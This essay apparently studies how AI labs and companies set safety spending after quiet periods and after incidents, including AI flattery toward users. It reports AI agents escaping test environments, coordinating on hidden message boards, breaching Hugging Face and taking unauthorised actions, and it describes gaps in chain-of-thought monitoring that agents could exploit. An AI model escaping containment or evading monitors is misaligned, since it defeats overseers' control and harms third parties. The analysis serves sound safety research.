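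OpenAI launched an update with good metrics despite a few experts' negative impressions, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B results had an advantage over testers' unease because no other measurement contradicted them. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. It used its tests for deception and hallucination (when a model makes things up) more to track progress than to stop a release. OpenAI therefore had no agreed way to weigh a tester's unease against A/B results, which were a normal reason to go ahead.

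Those results were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because people like flattery. Suppose, again with invented figures, that OpenAI initially saw a 10% chance that the update was seriously sycophantic. Suppose too that a sycophantic version had a 90% chance of winning the A/B test and a sound version had a 70% chance. The win should then have raised the probability of sycophancy only to 12.5%. If testers were four times as likely to report that something felt off about a sycophantic version as about a sound one, their report should have raised it to about 36%. That risk wouldn't justify abandoning the update, but it would easily justify another week of testing for a product with 500 million users.

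Commercial pressure may also have contributed. By then, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, and an update that raises it is hard to postpone. The published accounts can't show how much OpenAI misjudged the evidence and how much it wanted the result.

The case is good evidence that favourable early metrics can outweigh a warning in a company's decision to release a model. It isn't evidence that OpenAI cut a safety budget, since the company ran its usual checks and had no sycophancy test to remove. The metrics also came from a trial of this update, not from a long record of uneventful launches. Past launches may still have made the company less careful. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year and expected this one to be "fairly subtle".

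### A quick rollback and a slower discovery

Users complained immediately. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This partly supports iterative deployment, since real use exposed in three days what the tests had missed. It also shows why OpenAI could reasonably be less cautious than in 2019. The company runs ChatGPT on its own computers and can withdraw a bad version, whereas it could not have recalled GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. But withdrawing a version doesn't undo what happened while it was in use, and OpenAI had expanded the release from a small test to all its users in two days.

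Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI rolled back to, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that the "last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. OpenAI didn't roll back further because it wanted to keep the March version's improvements in maths, science and coding.

Excessive flattery is easy to spot in a single answer, but other harms were harder to see. In March, Altman and other leaders had received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. The reporters later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases don't prove that ChatGPT caused the crises, and the April update was live too briefly to account for most of them. But they show that the absence of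 recorded harm had been weak evidence of safety. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and weren't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI checked a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people. Many of them may have had these conditions anyway. But OpenAI had not designed its earlier monitoring to find this group, even though it had seen vulnerable people depend on Replika five years before. Learning from deployment requires an organisation to turn what it learns into a permanent check, and OpenAI hadn't done so.

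### Stricter launch rules and renewed pressure

In its first response, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The longer post-mortem changed the launch rules. OpenAI said it would:

- treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch
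- block launches on the basis of testers' impressions or indirect measures, even when A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release

The second rule directly addresses the April mistake. It also increases safety investment, because OpenAI agrees in advance to accept delays. But it doesn't specify how strong an impression has to be, so its effect depends on who makes the decision and what they would lose by waiting.

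GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and independent psychiatrists who tested it found it better at recognising mental health problems, but some users complained that it was cold. In mid-October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some restrictions, so that ChatGPT could be friendlier and adults could have erotic conversations with it.

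Here OpenAI did cite progress on safety as a reason to relax a precaution, which is closer to the claim than anything in the April decision. Outside tests had also found an improvement, so OpenAI had more than a clean record to rely on. But the new model had been public for only about two months, and the researcher who led those tests said it still couldn't pick up harmful patterns over long conversations. OpenAI had another motive. The same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

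These decisions don't show what OpenAI was spending on safety, and the best-known evidence on that is older. The company had promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the long-term risks of highly capable AI, but about six sources told *Fortune* in 2024 that it never delivered this, according to Nolan. Jan Leike, who co-led the team and resigned that year, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". If the sources are right, OpenAI did not make a safety investment it had promised, but the reason Leike gave was competition from products inside the company, not reassurance from a good record.

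## OpenAI's July 2026 incident: missed warnings and spending afterwards

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally for hacking ability left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some OpenAI employees had seen warning signs since late May. OpenAI's record with released products was weak evidence of how the agents would behave in an internal test. The company later published much of what its staff had noticed and some of what the response cost, which laboratories rarely do.

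### Eight weeks of warnings

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which summarises OpenAI's technical report. The July 17 message comes from Fortune (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued |
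| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity made an internal software service fail | The security team removed exposed passwords and keys, rebuilt the service and let evaluations resume |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data |
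| July 19–20 | A new alert led investigators to OpenAI's own agents | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation, told Hugging Face and went public on July 21 |

One OpenAI team knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the internet, though The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says the company "knew". According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the message board and of how significant the agents' communication was. At least two groups of their colleagues had seen the board by then.

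If OpenAI had stopped the evaluation on June 27, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, it might only have delayed the break-in. OpenAI interrupted its evaluations in early July but restarted them without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the agents had a new message board by July 8.

The on-call decision is also easier to criticise in hindsight, because security staff see many alerts and attention later goes mostly to the ones that preceded a disaster. But the responders had already traced this alert to something real, so their decision is harder to defend than ignoring a vague alarm would have been.

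### Tests that the monitors did not cover

OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, which would probably have helped. These automated systems read the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flag signs of misbehaviour. Before July, OpenAI ran them on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations involved in the incident.

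These evaluations also lacked safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers, because OpenAI was testing what the models could do. It later found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it during such a test.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. This was a sensible way to ration an expensive safeguard, but OpenAI misjudged which work was risky. The paper doesn't give a history of uneventful evaluations as a reason, or describe removing monitors that had once covered these tests. OpenAI therefore seems to have failed to extend protection as its models became more capable, rather than to have cut existing protection.

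OpenAI says the monitoring it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim deserves some caution because its researchers had improved the monitors using what they learned from the incident, so the monitors should detect that particular break-in. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the June 27 alert hadn't stopped anything.

The months before July seemed quiet partly because OpenAI wasn't looking for incidents. It has since reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In one case, an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and the authorities heard about it only in September. The growing list of incidents therefore doesn't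 show that the agents became more dangerous after July, because closer checking alone would have lengthened it.

### What the response cost

Immediately after the discovery, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, and then restored this work piece by piece. In August it announced several larger measures:

- It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release.
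- Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold.
- It had moved staff to security, safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend).
- It now required monitoring of all training and evaluation in which its more capable models used tools.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had also "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitors, in remarks that thezvi quotes. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources towards safety too. But OpenAI hasn't said how many people or how much computing power it moved, so outsiders can't work out the total.

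OpenAI had another reason for the extra spending besides the break-in. On August 7, early tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI told Axios that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Some of the response therefore followed from what the tests showed about Astra's abilities, and would have been justified even without the break-in.

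The most precise cost figure is for monitoring, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the computing it covers. If a monitored model uses $100 of computing, the monitors use about $20 more. That is much less than 20% of the company's computing. If the monitors covered a quarter of everything OpenAI ran, they would add about 5% to the total. (The 20% that OpenAI once promised to its team on long-term risks was a share of the company's computing power, so the two figures are unrelated.)

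The cost of monitoring rises automatically with use, which is an advantage over a fixed safety budget. OpenAI says it won't pass this cost on to customers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The company would therefore save money by weakening the monitors, and after a year without incidents someone may well suggest doing so.

The losses from delay are harder to measure, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some unusual data. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply after July 20, when OpenAI shut down a service that its training relied on. From then until August 6, most of the Astra-class computing went to testing safety and security improvements instead of ordinary research.

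By contrast, researchers quickly found other uses for most of the chips freed by the restrictions on Astra after August 7. Over the following week, computing for Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, while computing for other models rose by 17%, enough to offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing in the runs OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%, so the company gave up much less than the 59% drop suggests. The restrictions may still have made OpenAI safer, since Astra was the model with the worrying abilities.

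### A second escape and a second pause

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20, soon after the new measures were introduced, an internal research model reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have been closed. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

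OpenAI's August rules told staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this was such an alert, staff missed the limit by about two hours. That delay was still far shorter than the eight weeks between the first sighting in May and the discovery in July, though OpenAI's detection had improved more than its response.

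OpenAI paused again, this time stopping training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1 with internet access barred. It is unclear whether the largest planned run has restarted.

So far, the changes OpenAI has announced have mostly tightened the August measures. But the company hasn't yet had a long quiet period, so we can't tell whether the measures would last through one.

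Spending on monitors also doesn't show how well they work. In October, the AI evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review they had done of OpenAI's internal monitoring system earlier in the year. They had found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

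### Anthropic's 6% estimate

Anthropic has published a figure closer to a safety budget. In a September 17 analysis, it estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development done by AI systems used about 12%.

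An estimate from a single week can't show whether safety investment is rising or falling. Even a series of estimates could be misread, because safety's share of computing can fall while the amount rises. If a laboratory doubled its research computing and the safety share fell from 8% to 6%, safety researchers would have 50% more computing than before. Whether that was enough would depend on how much more dangerous the new models were.

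The 6% also can't be compared with OpenAI's 20% because the two are different ratios, and both could be true of the same company. Anthropic divided its safety computing by all its research computing, while OpenAI divided the cost of its monitors by the cost of the work they watch.

The estimate is most useful as a baseline, because it covers a week that fell before Anthropic reported two incidents of its own in late July. In one of them, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. If Anthropic repeats the calculation with the same definitions, outsiders can see whether the safety share rose after the incidents and whether it fell again later.

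Anthropic had begun increasing one kind of safety investment about three months before the incidents. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April.

### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

Poor internal communication is the best-supported explanation for the decision to resume testing in July. The people in charge didn't know what their colleagues had seen, and OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run. But poor communication doesn't explain the decision on June 27, when the responders knew about the message board and still let the evaluation continue.

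A simple failure to foresee the danger better explains the missing monitors. OpenAI had tested the environment and thought it was secure, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody there knew about. Yet the company had some reason to expect trouble. Earlier models would stop when they reached the limits of their environment, but OpenAI had already seen an unreleased model that often kept trying and looked for ways around them. After late May, staff didn't need to foresee that agents could reach the internet, because some of them had watched it happen.

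OpenAI's response to that persistent model is evidence against plain complacency. The company withdrew it from internal use for further testing, although employees liked it and losing it slowed their work, according to the OpenAI researcher known as roon, quoted by thezvi. OpenAI could therefore act on a warning, despite the disruption, when the warning reached the right people.

No published account shows that anyone kept the June evaluation running to save time, though competition may have contributed less directly, for example by leaving too few people to follow up on odd results. OpenAI faced much the same rivals in August, when it accepted weeks of delay, so competition alone can't explain how much the company spent on safety before July.

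That before-and-after comparison is some of the best evidence available on how an AI laboratory responds to its record. OpenAI increased its safety investment within weeks of a bad result, which suggests that it would have spent more earlier if the danger had been visible. But the Astra finding came during the same weeks and public pressure was growing, so the bad result may not explain the whole increase. The comparison also shows only that a bad record can raise spending, not whether a good record had lowered it or kept it from rising.

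The on-call staff may have felt reassured because the behaviour seen in May had not led to any harm that they knew of. This would fit the pattern at NASA, but the staff's reasons are not public.

### The argument that laboratories are normalising deviance

Barkett and colleagues argued in September 2026 that the problem goes well beyond one company. They apply Vaughan's theory of how departures from a standard come to seem normal, and identify four mechanisms that they think already operate in AI laboratories. Pressure to release products puts the burden of proof on people who urge caution. Past success reassures people. Dividing work between teams keeps warnings from those with the authority to act, a problem Vaughan called structural secrecy. Outside oversight is weak because laboratories largely write, test and enforce their own safety rules.

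The second mechanism is closest to the claim about good metrics. Barkett and colleagues argue that each generation of models released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, even though the next is more capable. They want laboratories to treat earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof" and produce new evidence of safety for every generation.

They cite the Hugging Face incident as a sign that the concern is no longer hypothetical. The incident is good evidence of structural secrecy, since the July leaders lacked information that other staff had. It is weaker evidence that past success had reassured people, because nobody has shown that uneventful earlier tests led OpenAI to leave the monitors off. NASA's managers examined the seal damage and formally accepted it flight after flight. The nearest equivalent in this incident is the June 27 decision,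 a single judgement by on-call staff.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that the resignations of safety researchers and the revisions of safety policies fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions as well as organisations that are drifting. They also acknowledge that AI laboratories know much more about this kind of danger than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. But they argue that awareness won't prevent drift if the pressures and reporting lines stay the same. This is plausible but, as they concede, hard to verify.

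### Trying their test on three policy revisions

Their test covers both the wording and the timing of policy revisions. If laboratories are drifting, the wording should become more permissive, and clauses that allow for competitors' behaviour should become entrenched. If laboratories are learning, thresholds should become more precise or stricter as new safety information arrives. Three revisions give different results.

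| Revision | Main change | Reason or trigger | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Allowed for rivals' releases, and gave more attention to misbehaviour by models in internal use | Growing capabilities, according to OpenAI | Both |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped a pledge to pause development | Rivals who would not pause, among other reasons | Drift |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Began rewriting its framework and required more monitoring | The break-in and the Astra finding | Learning |

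The 2025 revision is the hardest to classify. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This is almost exactly the kind of clause we would expect from drift. But OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a safety reason for the revision as a whole: more capable models depend more on real-world safeguards.

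AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "totally inadequate" but "clearly better" than the old one, partly because it took misaligned models inside the company more seriously. The July incident supports both judgements, because OpenAI had identified a closely related danger more than a year earlier, but its monitors still didn't cover the evaluations in which the agents escaped.

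The August 2026 change looks much more like learning. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite followed the break-in and the finding about Astra, and the measures OpenAI had already adopted were stricter than before. However, learning from accidents is a weak standard, because an organisation can meet it by tightening its rules after every disaster and still loosen them in every quiet period.

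Three well-known revisions are far too few to show whether competition influences such changes, and their timing is weak evidence because competitors make important moves so often. Suppose rival laboratories release two major models a month on average, at random times. About 86% of dates would then fall within a month after a release, so most revisions would seem to follow a competitor's move even if competition had no influence on them. Researchers would learn more from the direction of each change and from documents written while it was being discussed.

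The two predictions also don't cover a laboratory that loosens a rule after a year without incidents and without prompting from a rival, which is the case most relevant to clean records. None of the three revisions is clearly an example of this.

### Whether the incident restored vigilance

The opposing view is that one large incident was enough to make the laboratories careful again. Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development of the most advanced AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called OpenAI's pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

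These steps were costly, or at least public, and shouldn't be dismissed as publicity. They fit the research showing that airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They also support part of the claim about clean records, because if the incident restored vigilance, vigilance must have been too low beforehand.

The improvement may not last. In Reason's model of organisations, improvements made after a scare fade as people forget to be afraid. Axios reported that market pressure would affect how long the efforts continue, and that several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were "a good first step" but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable limits instead of one-off decisions.

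Public statements are a poor guide to what a laboratory is doing. Constantin reported on August 19 that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed a pause of several weeks that had probably begun by the time of Constantin's report.

Outside reviewers can provide better evidence, though they also depend on what a laboratory lets them see. METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic said it would work with METR on an outside review of its incidents, according to Nolan.

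In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The risk may be low because the models behave well and have strong safeguards, or only because they are too weak to cause a catastrophe. If limited capability is the main reason, the lack of catastrophes so far doesn't justify spending less on safety, because it doesn't show whether the models would behave well with more power. As models become more capable, that protection weakens, and Anthropic would need better training or safeguards just to keep the risk where it is.

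## Company security budgets after quiet years and after breaches

OpenAI increased its spending on safety within weeks of discovering the Hugging Face break-in. Most organisations that use AI are ordinary companies, and for many of them the nearest thing to a safety budget is their cybersecurity budget, which also helps protect any AI tools connected to their data and systems. If clean records reduce safety investment, these budgets should shrink, or fail to keep up with the risk, after a few years without a breach.

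Companies rarely publish what they spend on security, so it is hard to check whether their budgets fall after quiet years and rise after breaches. There is good evidence that organisations buy more protection after something goes wrong, but much less that they cut it after a quiet period. The best measurements of both the increase and the decrease come from households.

### Flood insurance in the years after a flood

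Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied how Americans buy flood insurance. Ordinary home insurance excludes flood damage, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price and doesn't raise it for people whose homes have flooded, so price changes can't explain a change in purchases after a flood.

The main analysis tracked policies per person in each community from 1990 to 2007, before and after large floods. It adjusted for permanent differences between communities and for yearly trends in each state. After those adjustments, which communities flood in a given year should be close to random, so the communities that did not flood show roughly what would have happened in the flooded ones without a flood.

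In the year of a flood, the number of policies per person was 8% higher than in the year before. It peaked at 9% higher the following year and then steadily declined. After nine years there was no detectable difference. When another flood hit the same community, the same rise and decline followed.

Homeowners should have learned little from a new flood, because most communities already had decades of flood records and public maps of the danger. Gallagher simulated people who estimated the risk from 50 years of records, but their estimates didn't match the pattern of flood insurance purchases. Simulated people who relied mostly on recent floods matched it better. Suppose a town has had five floods in 50 years and then has another. A resident who knows the whole record would raise their estimate of the yearly risk from 10% to about 12%. A resident who goes by only the last five years might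 raise it from zero to 20%, then lower it to zero again after five years without a flood.

Television had a similar but smaller effect. Communities that didn't flood but shared a local TV market with a flooded area increased their purchases by about a third as much as the flooded communities did. They responded just as strongly when the flooded area had a different flood history from theirs, which suggests they didn't consider how relevant the news was to them.

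People may have forgotten earlier floods, or newcomers may never have known about them. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities, which supports the second explanation. But if that explanation were right, counties where more people moved in should also have had a larger rise after a flood, and they did not. The distinction matters for companies too, because a security team can lose its knowledge of a breach through staff turnover even if nobody forgets it.

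The study is strong evidence that quiet years can undo the response to a disaster. Purchases only fell back to their earlier level, so it doesn't show that quiet years reduce protection below that level. Some homeowners may have been right to drop their policies, since most paid 30 to 40% more than the government's estimate of their expected damage. Companies also differ from homeowners in having auditors, regulators and security staff, who may remember a danger when others don't.

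### Why a company might wait for a breach

A company can put off buying protection even if it doesn't believe it is safe. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) revisits an example that Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn published in 2003. In the example, a company can hire security consultants for the rest of the year for a fixed fee of $1 million. The consultants would prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and after one month the company will know which.

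If it hires them immediately, the expected saving is $120,000 a month, or $1.44 million over the year. Subtracting the fee leaves $440,000. If it waits a month, it will hire them only if the losses turn out to be high, which has a 50% chance. They would then save $2.2 million over the remaining 11 months, or $1.2 million after the fee. Waiting is therefore worth $600,000 on average, which is $160,000 more than hiring them immediately.

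The argument works because the first month costs little and is informative, which is no longer true if serious breaches are possible. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each month of a $20 million breach that the consultants would prevent. This adds $200,000 to their expected monthly value, so they are worth hiring however the uncertainty resolves. Waiting would then only leave the company unprotected for a month, at an expected cost of $320,000. The company would also learn almost nothing from a month without a large breach, since there was a 99% chance of that anyway.

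Waiting is therefore sensible when losses are frequent and minor, but often a mistake when they are rare and severe. In both cases the company spends little until something goes wrong, so to an outsider it looks much like a company with complacent managers.

### What companies do after a breach

Gordon and colleagues examined four companies with well-known breaches (Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase) and found that such firms significantly increased their security spending immediately afterwards. Target, for example, told investors it would "accelerate a previously planned investment of approximately $100 million" in chip-card technology. But Target had already invested hundreds of millions of dollars in security over several years, so its breach is hard to attribute simply to neglect. The researchers also surveyed finance and technology executives at 171 firms. A recent major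 breach was one of the best predictors of the share of the technology budget spent on security, although a single survey can't show whether that share had fallen before the breach.

Hiring data suggest a smaller response. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) compared firms' job advertisements before and after breaches with those of other firms over the same period. A breach made a firm about two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job, with the strongest effect three months after the announcement. Breaches raised advertising for lawyers and public-relations staff by a similar amount. Security hiring rose more after breaches that attracted a lot of news coverage and online searches, but this publicity had a much weaker effect on hiring for the other jobs. Publicity seems to affect how much people do about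 a danger, as it does with televised floods.

After a breach, companies spend some money on protecting their reputation rather than their data. *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures* (2019) found that in the two years after a breach, 72 hospitals spent 64% more a year on advertising than comparable hospitals. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 252%.

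Security spending may not buy much protection. *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows* (Roddel, 2018) describes research by Corey Angst and others in which hospitals that used more security systems did not have fewer breaches. Bana and colleagues cite the same research to distinguish real security, which they compare to installing an alarm, from symbolic security, which they compare to putting up an alarm company's sticker. Other studies have found that security products bought before an incident do make a breach less likely. Spending can therefore help, but the hospital result is a reason to measure protection directly where possible.

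*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for clean records because it also followed organisations with no known attack. It matched each of 102 US organisations that had publicly disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 to one of these, of similar size and in the same industry. (In ransomware attacks, criminals typically lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them unless it pays.) The study used a commercial database to compare the security products that the two groups had in 2018 and 2022, with particular attention to four core kinds of protection: firewalls, control over who can log in, protection for individual devices, and systems that collect and analyse security alerts.

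| Average per organisation | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security products | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 |
| Core kinds of protection, out of four | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 |

The organisations without a known attack doubled their number of products, which is evidence against the idea that companies cut security when nothing goes wrong. But their coverage of the four core kinds of product stayed flat, while the attacked group's rose by almost half. This looks more like a failure to raise protection than a cut. The gap in core coverage is unlikely to be due to chance, though the gap in total products could be.

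The database classified products differently in 2022 and probably covered more of them, so some of the growth in both groups may not be real. Comparisons between the groups are more reliable because the change affected both. The study also counted products, not spending. Some of the "not attacked" organisations may have kept an attack secret.

As with OpenAI's response to its July incident, the comparison shows the effect of a bad event, not of a long quiet period. To measure the effect of quiet years, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar companies that had gone, say, two years and ten years without a breach.

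### What surveys of companies using AI can show

IBM sponsors a yearly survey of companies that have recently had a data breach. It also sells security products and consulting, so it has a commercial interest in the results. According to IBM (2025), 49% of the companies planned to invest in security after their breach, down from 63% the year before. The figure was 64% in IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026). Companies may not carry out these plans, but if the figures are even roughly accurate, many companies don't intend to spend more on security even after a breach.

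IBM also reports that companies are starting to act before an incident. In May 2026 the Ponemon Institute, which runs the survey, recontacted the 602 companies in that year's study, and 456 replied. Of those, 356 had heard about the hacking abilities of the most advanced AI models, such as Anthropic's Mythos. IBM says 85% planned to spend more on security after learning about them. This is some evidence that news of a danger can raise spending without a new incident. However, every company in the follow-up had recently suffered a breach, so the results don't show how companies without a recent breach responded.

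The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) surveyed 804 executives, academics and officials from 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* (2026). The survey did not select companies because they had been breached. The share of organisations with a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In 2026, 40% checked periodically and 24% checked only once, while about a third still had no process.

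The Forum thinks the increase reflects growing awareness of AI's risks. This is plausible, since 87% of respondents said AI-related weaknesses were the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, and it suggests that companies can respond to a danger before it harms them. But the survey doesn't separate organisations that had suffered an AI incident from those that hadn't. The survey also measures only whether a check exists, so a short questionnaire to a supplier could count.

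Budgets can also change for reasons unrelated to a company's record. In the same survey, 12% of organisations in North America and 13% in Latin America and the Caribbean said they had cut security budgets because of geopolitical instability. Regulation can have the opposite effect. Gordon (2007) told Congress in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector* that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on financial reporting, had given listed companies a strong reason to do more about security because it required sound internal controls. Gordon acknowledged that nobody had tested this directly.

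In the 2026 survey behind IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about one in five companies reported a breach involving their AI models or applications. Of those companies, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI, which limit who can use a system and what data it can reach. Many of the other companies lacked them too, since only 40% of all the companies surveyed used such controls. If exactly one in five had an AI breach, then about 48% of the others had controls, compared with 8% of those with an AI breach.

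This is still a large difference, and it fits the view that the controls prevent breaches. But a company that has just had an AI breach may judge its controls more harshly than one that hasn't, and the survey included only companies that had suffered some kind of breach. The survey also doesn't show why the controls were missing. Managers may have felt reassured by months of trouble-free use, or they may have rushed to adopt the tools without considering controls at all.

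After their breach, more than half of the companies planned to buy tools for securing and governing AI, which IBM says is an 88% increase on the year before.

### When a low breach rate justifies a cut

Gordon pointed out in the same testimony that the better a company's security is, the fewer losses it will see. In a simple model of a company's costs, overlooking this can be expensive.

Let s be yearly spending on security in millions of dollars, p the yearly chance of a serious breach with no protection at all, and L the loss from such a breach. Each extra dollar usually prevents less than the one before, so suppose that spending s multiplies the chance of a breach by e^(−ks), where k measures how effective the spending is. The expected yearly cost is then

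s + pL × e^(−ks)

Take p = 0.2, L = 100 and k = 1. Without protection, the company would lose an average of $20 million a year. The first $1 million of spending cuts the yearly risk from 20% to about 7%, whereas the fourth cuts it only from 1% to about 0.4%. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best level of spending:

s = ln(kpL) / k = ln(20), or about 3

When the company spends $3 million on security, the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. The yearly risk of a breach is then 1%, and the total expected cost is about $4 million, with $3 million for security and $1 million in expected breach losses.

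Suppose a new manager mistakes the 1% for the risk the company would face without protection. With p = 0.01, the same formula gives ln(1) = 0, so the manager stops all security spending and expects the total cost to fall from $4 million to $1 million. Instead, it rises to $20 million.

The company might not discover the mistake for some time. It has an 80% chance of getting through the first year without a breach and a 51% chance of getting through three. After three years without a breach, it would have saved $9 million, and the manager would have a clean record to justify the decision.

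A different manager might have independent evidence that p has fallen. For example, the company may have shut down an old system that attackers used to break into similar firms, and outside testers may have found that break-ins are now much harder even with the other defences switched off. If p is now 2%, the best level of spending is ln(2), or about $0.7 million, so a large cut is justified.

| Risk without protection | Spending | Actual yearly risk | Expected yearly cost |
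|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3 million (best level) | 1% | $4 million |
| 20% | $2 million | 2.7% | $4.7 million |
| 20% | $0 | 20% | $20 million |
| 2% | $3 million | 0.1% | $3.1 million |
| 2% | $0.7 million (best level) | 1% | $1.7 million |

Either manager would learn little about p from the company's own breach record. Suppose they think p is equally likely to be 20% or 2%, and the company has spent $3 million a year for ten years without a breach. That record had a 90% chance if p is 20% and a 99% chance if p is 2%, so the probability that p is 20% falls only from 50% to 48%.

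Companies that spend the right amount are even harder to tell apart. In this model, the best level of spending leaves a yearly risk of 1/(kL), here 1%, unless p is already lower than that. A company in great danger and one in little danger would have equally good records, but only the first would face a disaster if it stopped spending. To learn about p, managers need evidence that doesn't depend on the protection working, such as the number of attacks their defences blocked or the experience of similar companies with weaker defences.

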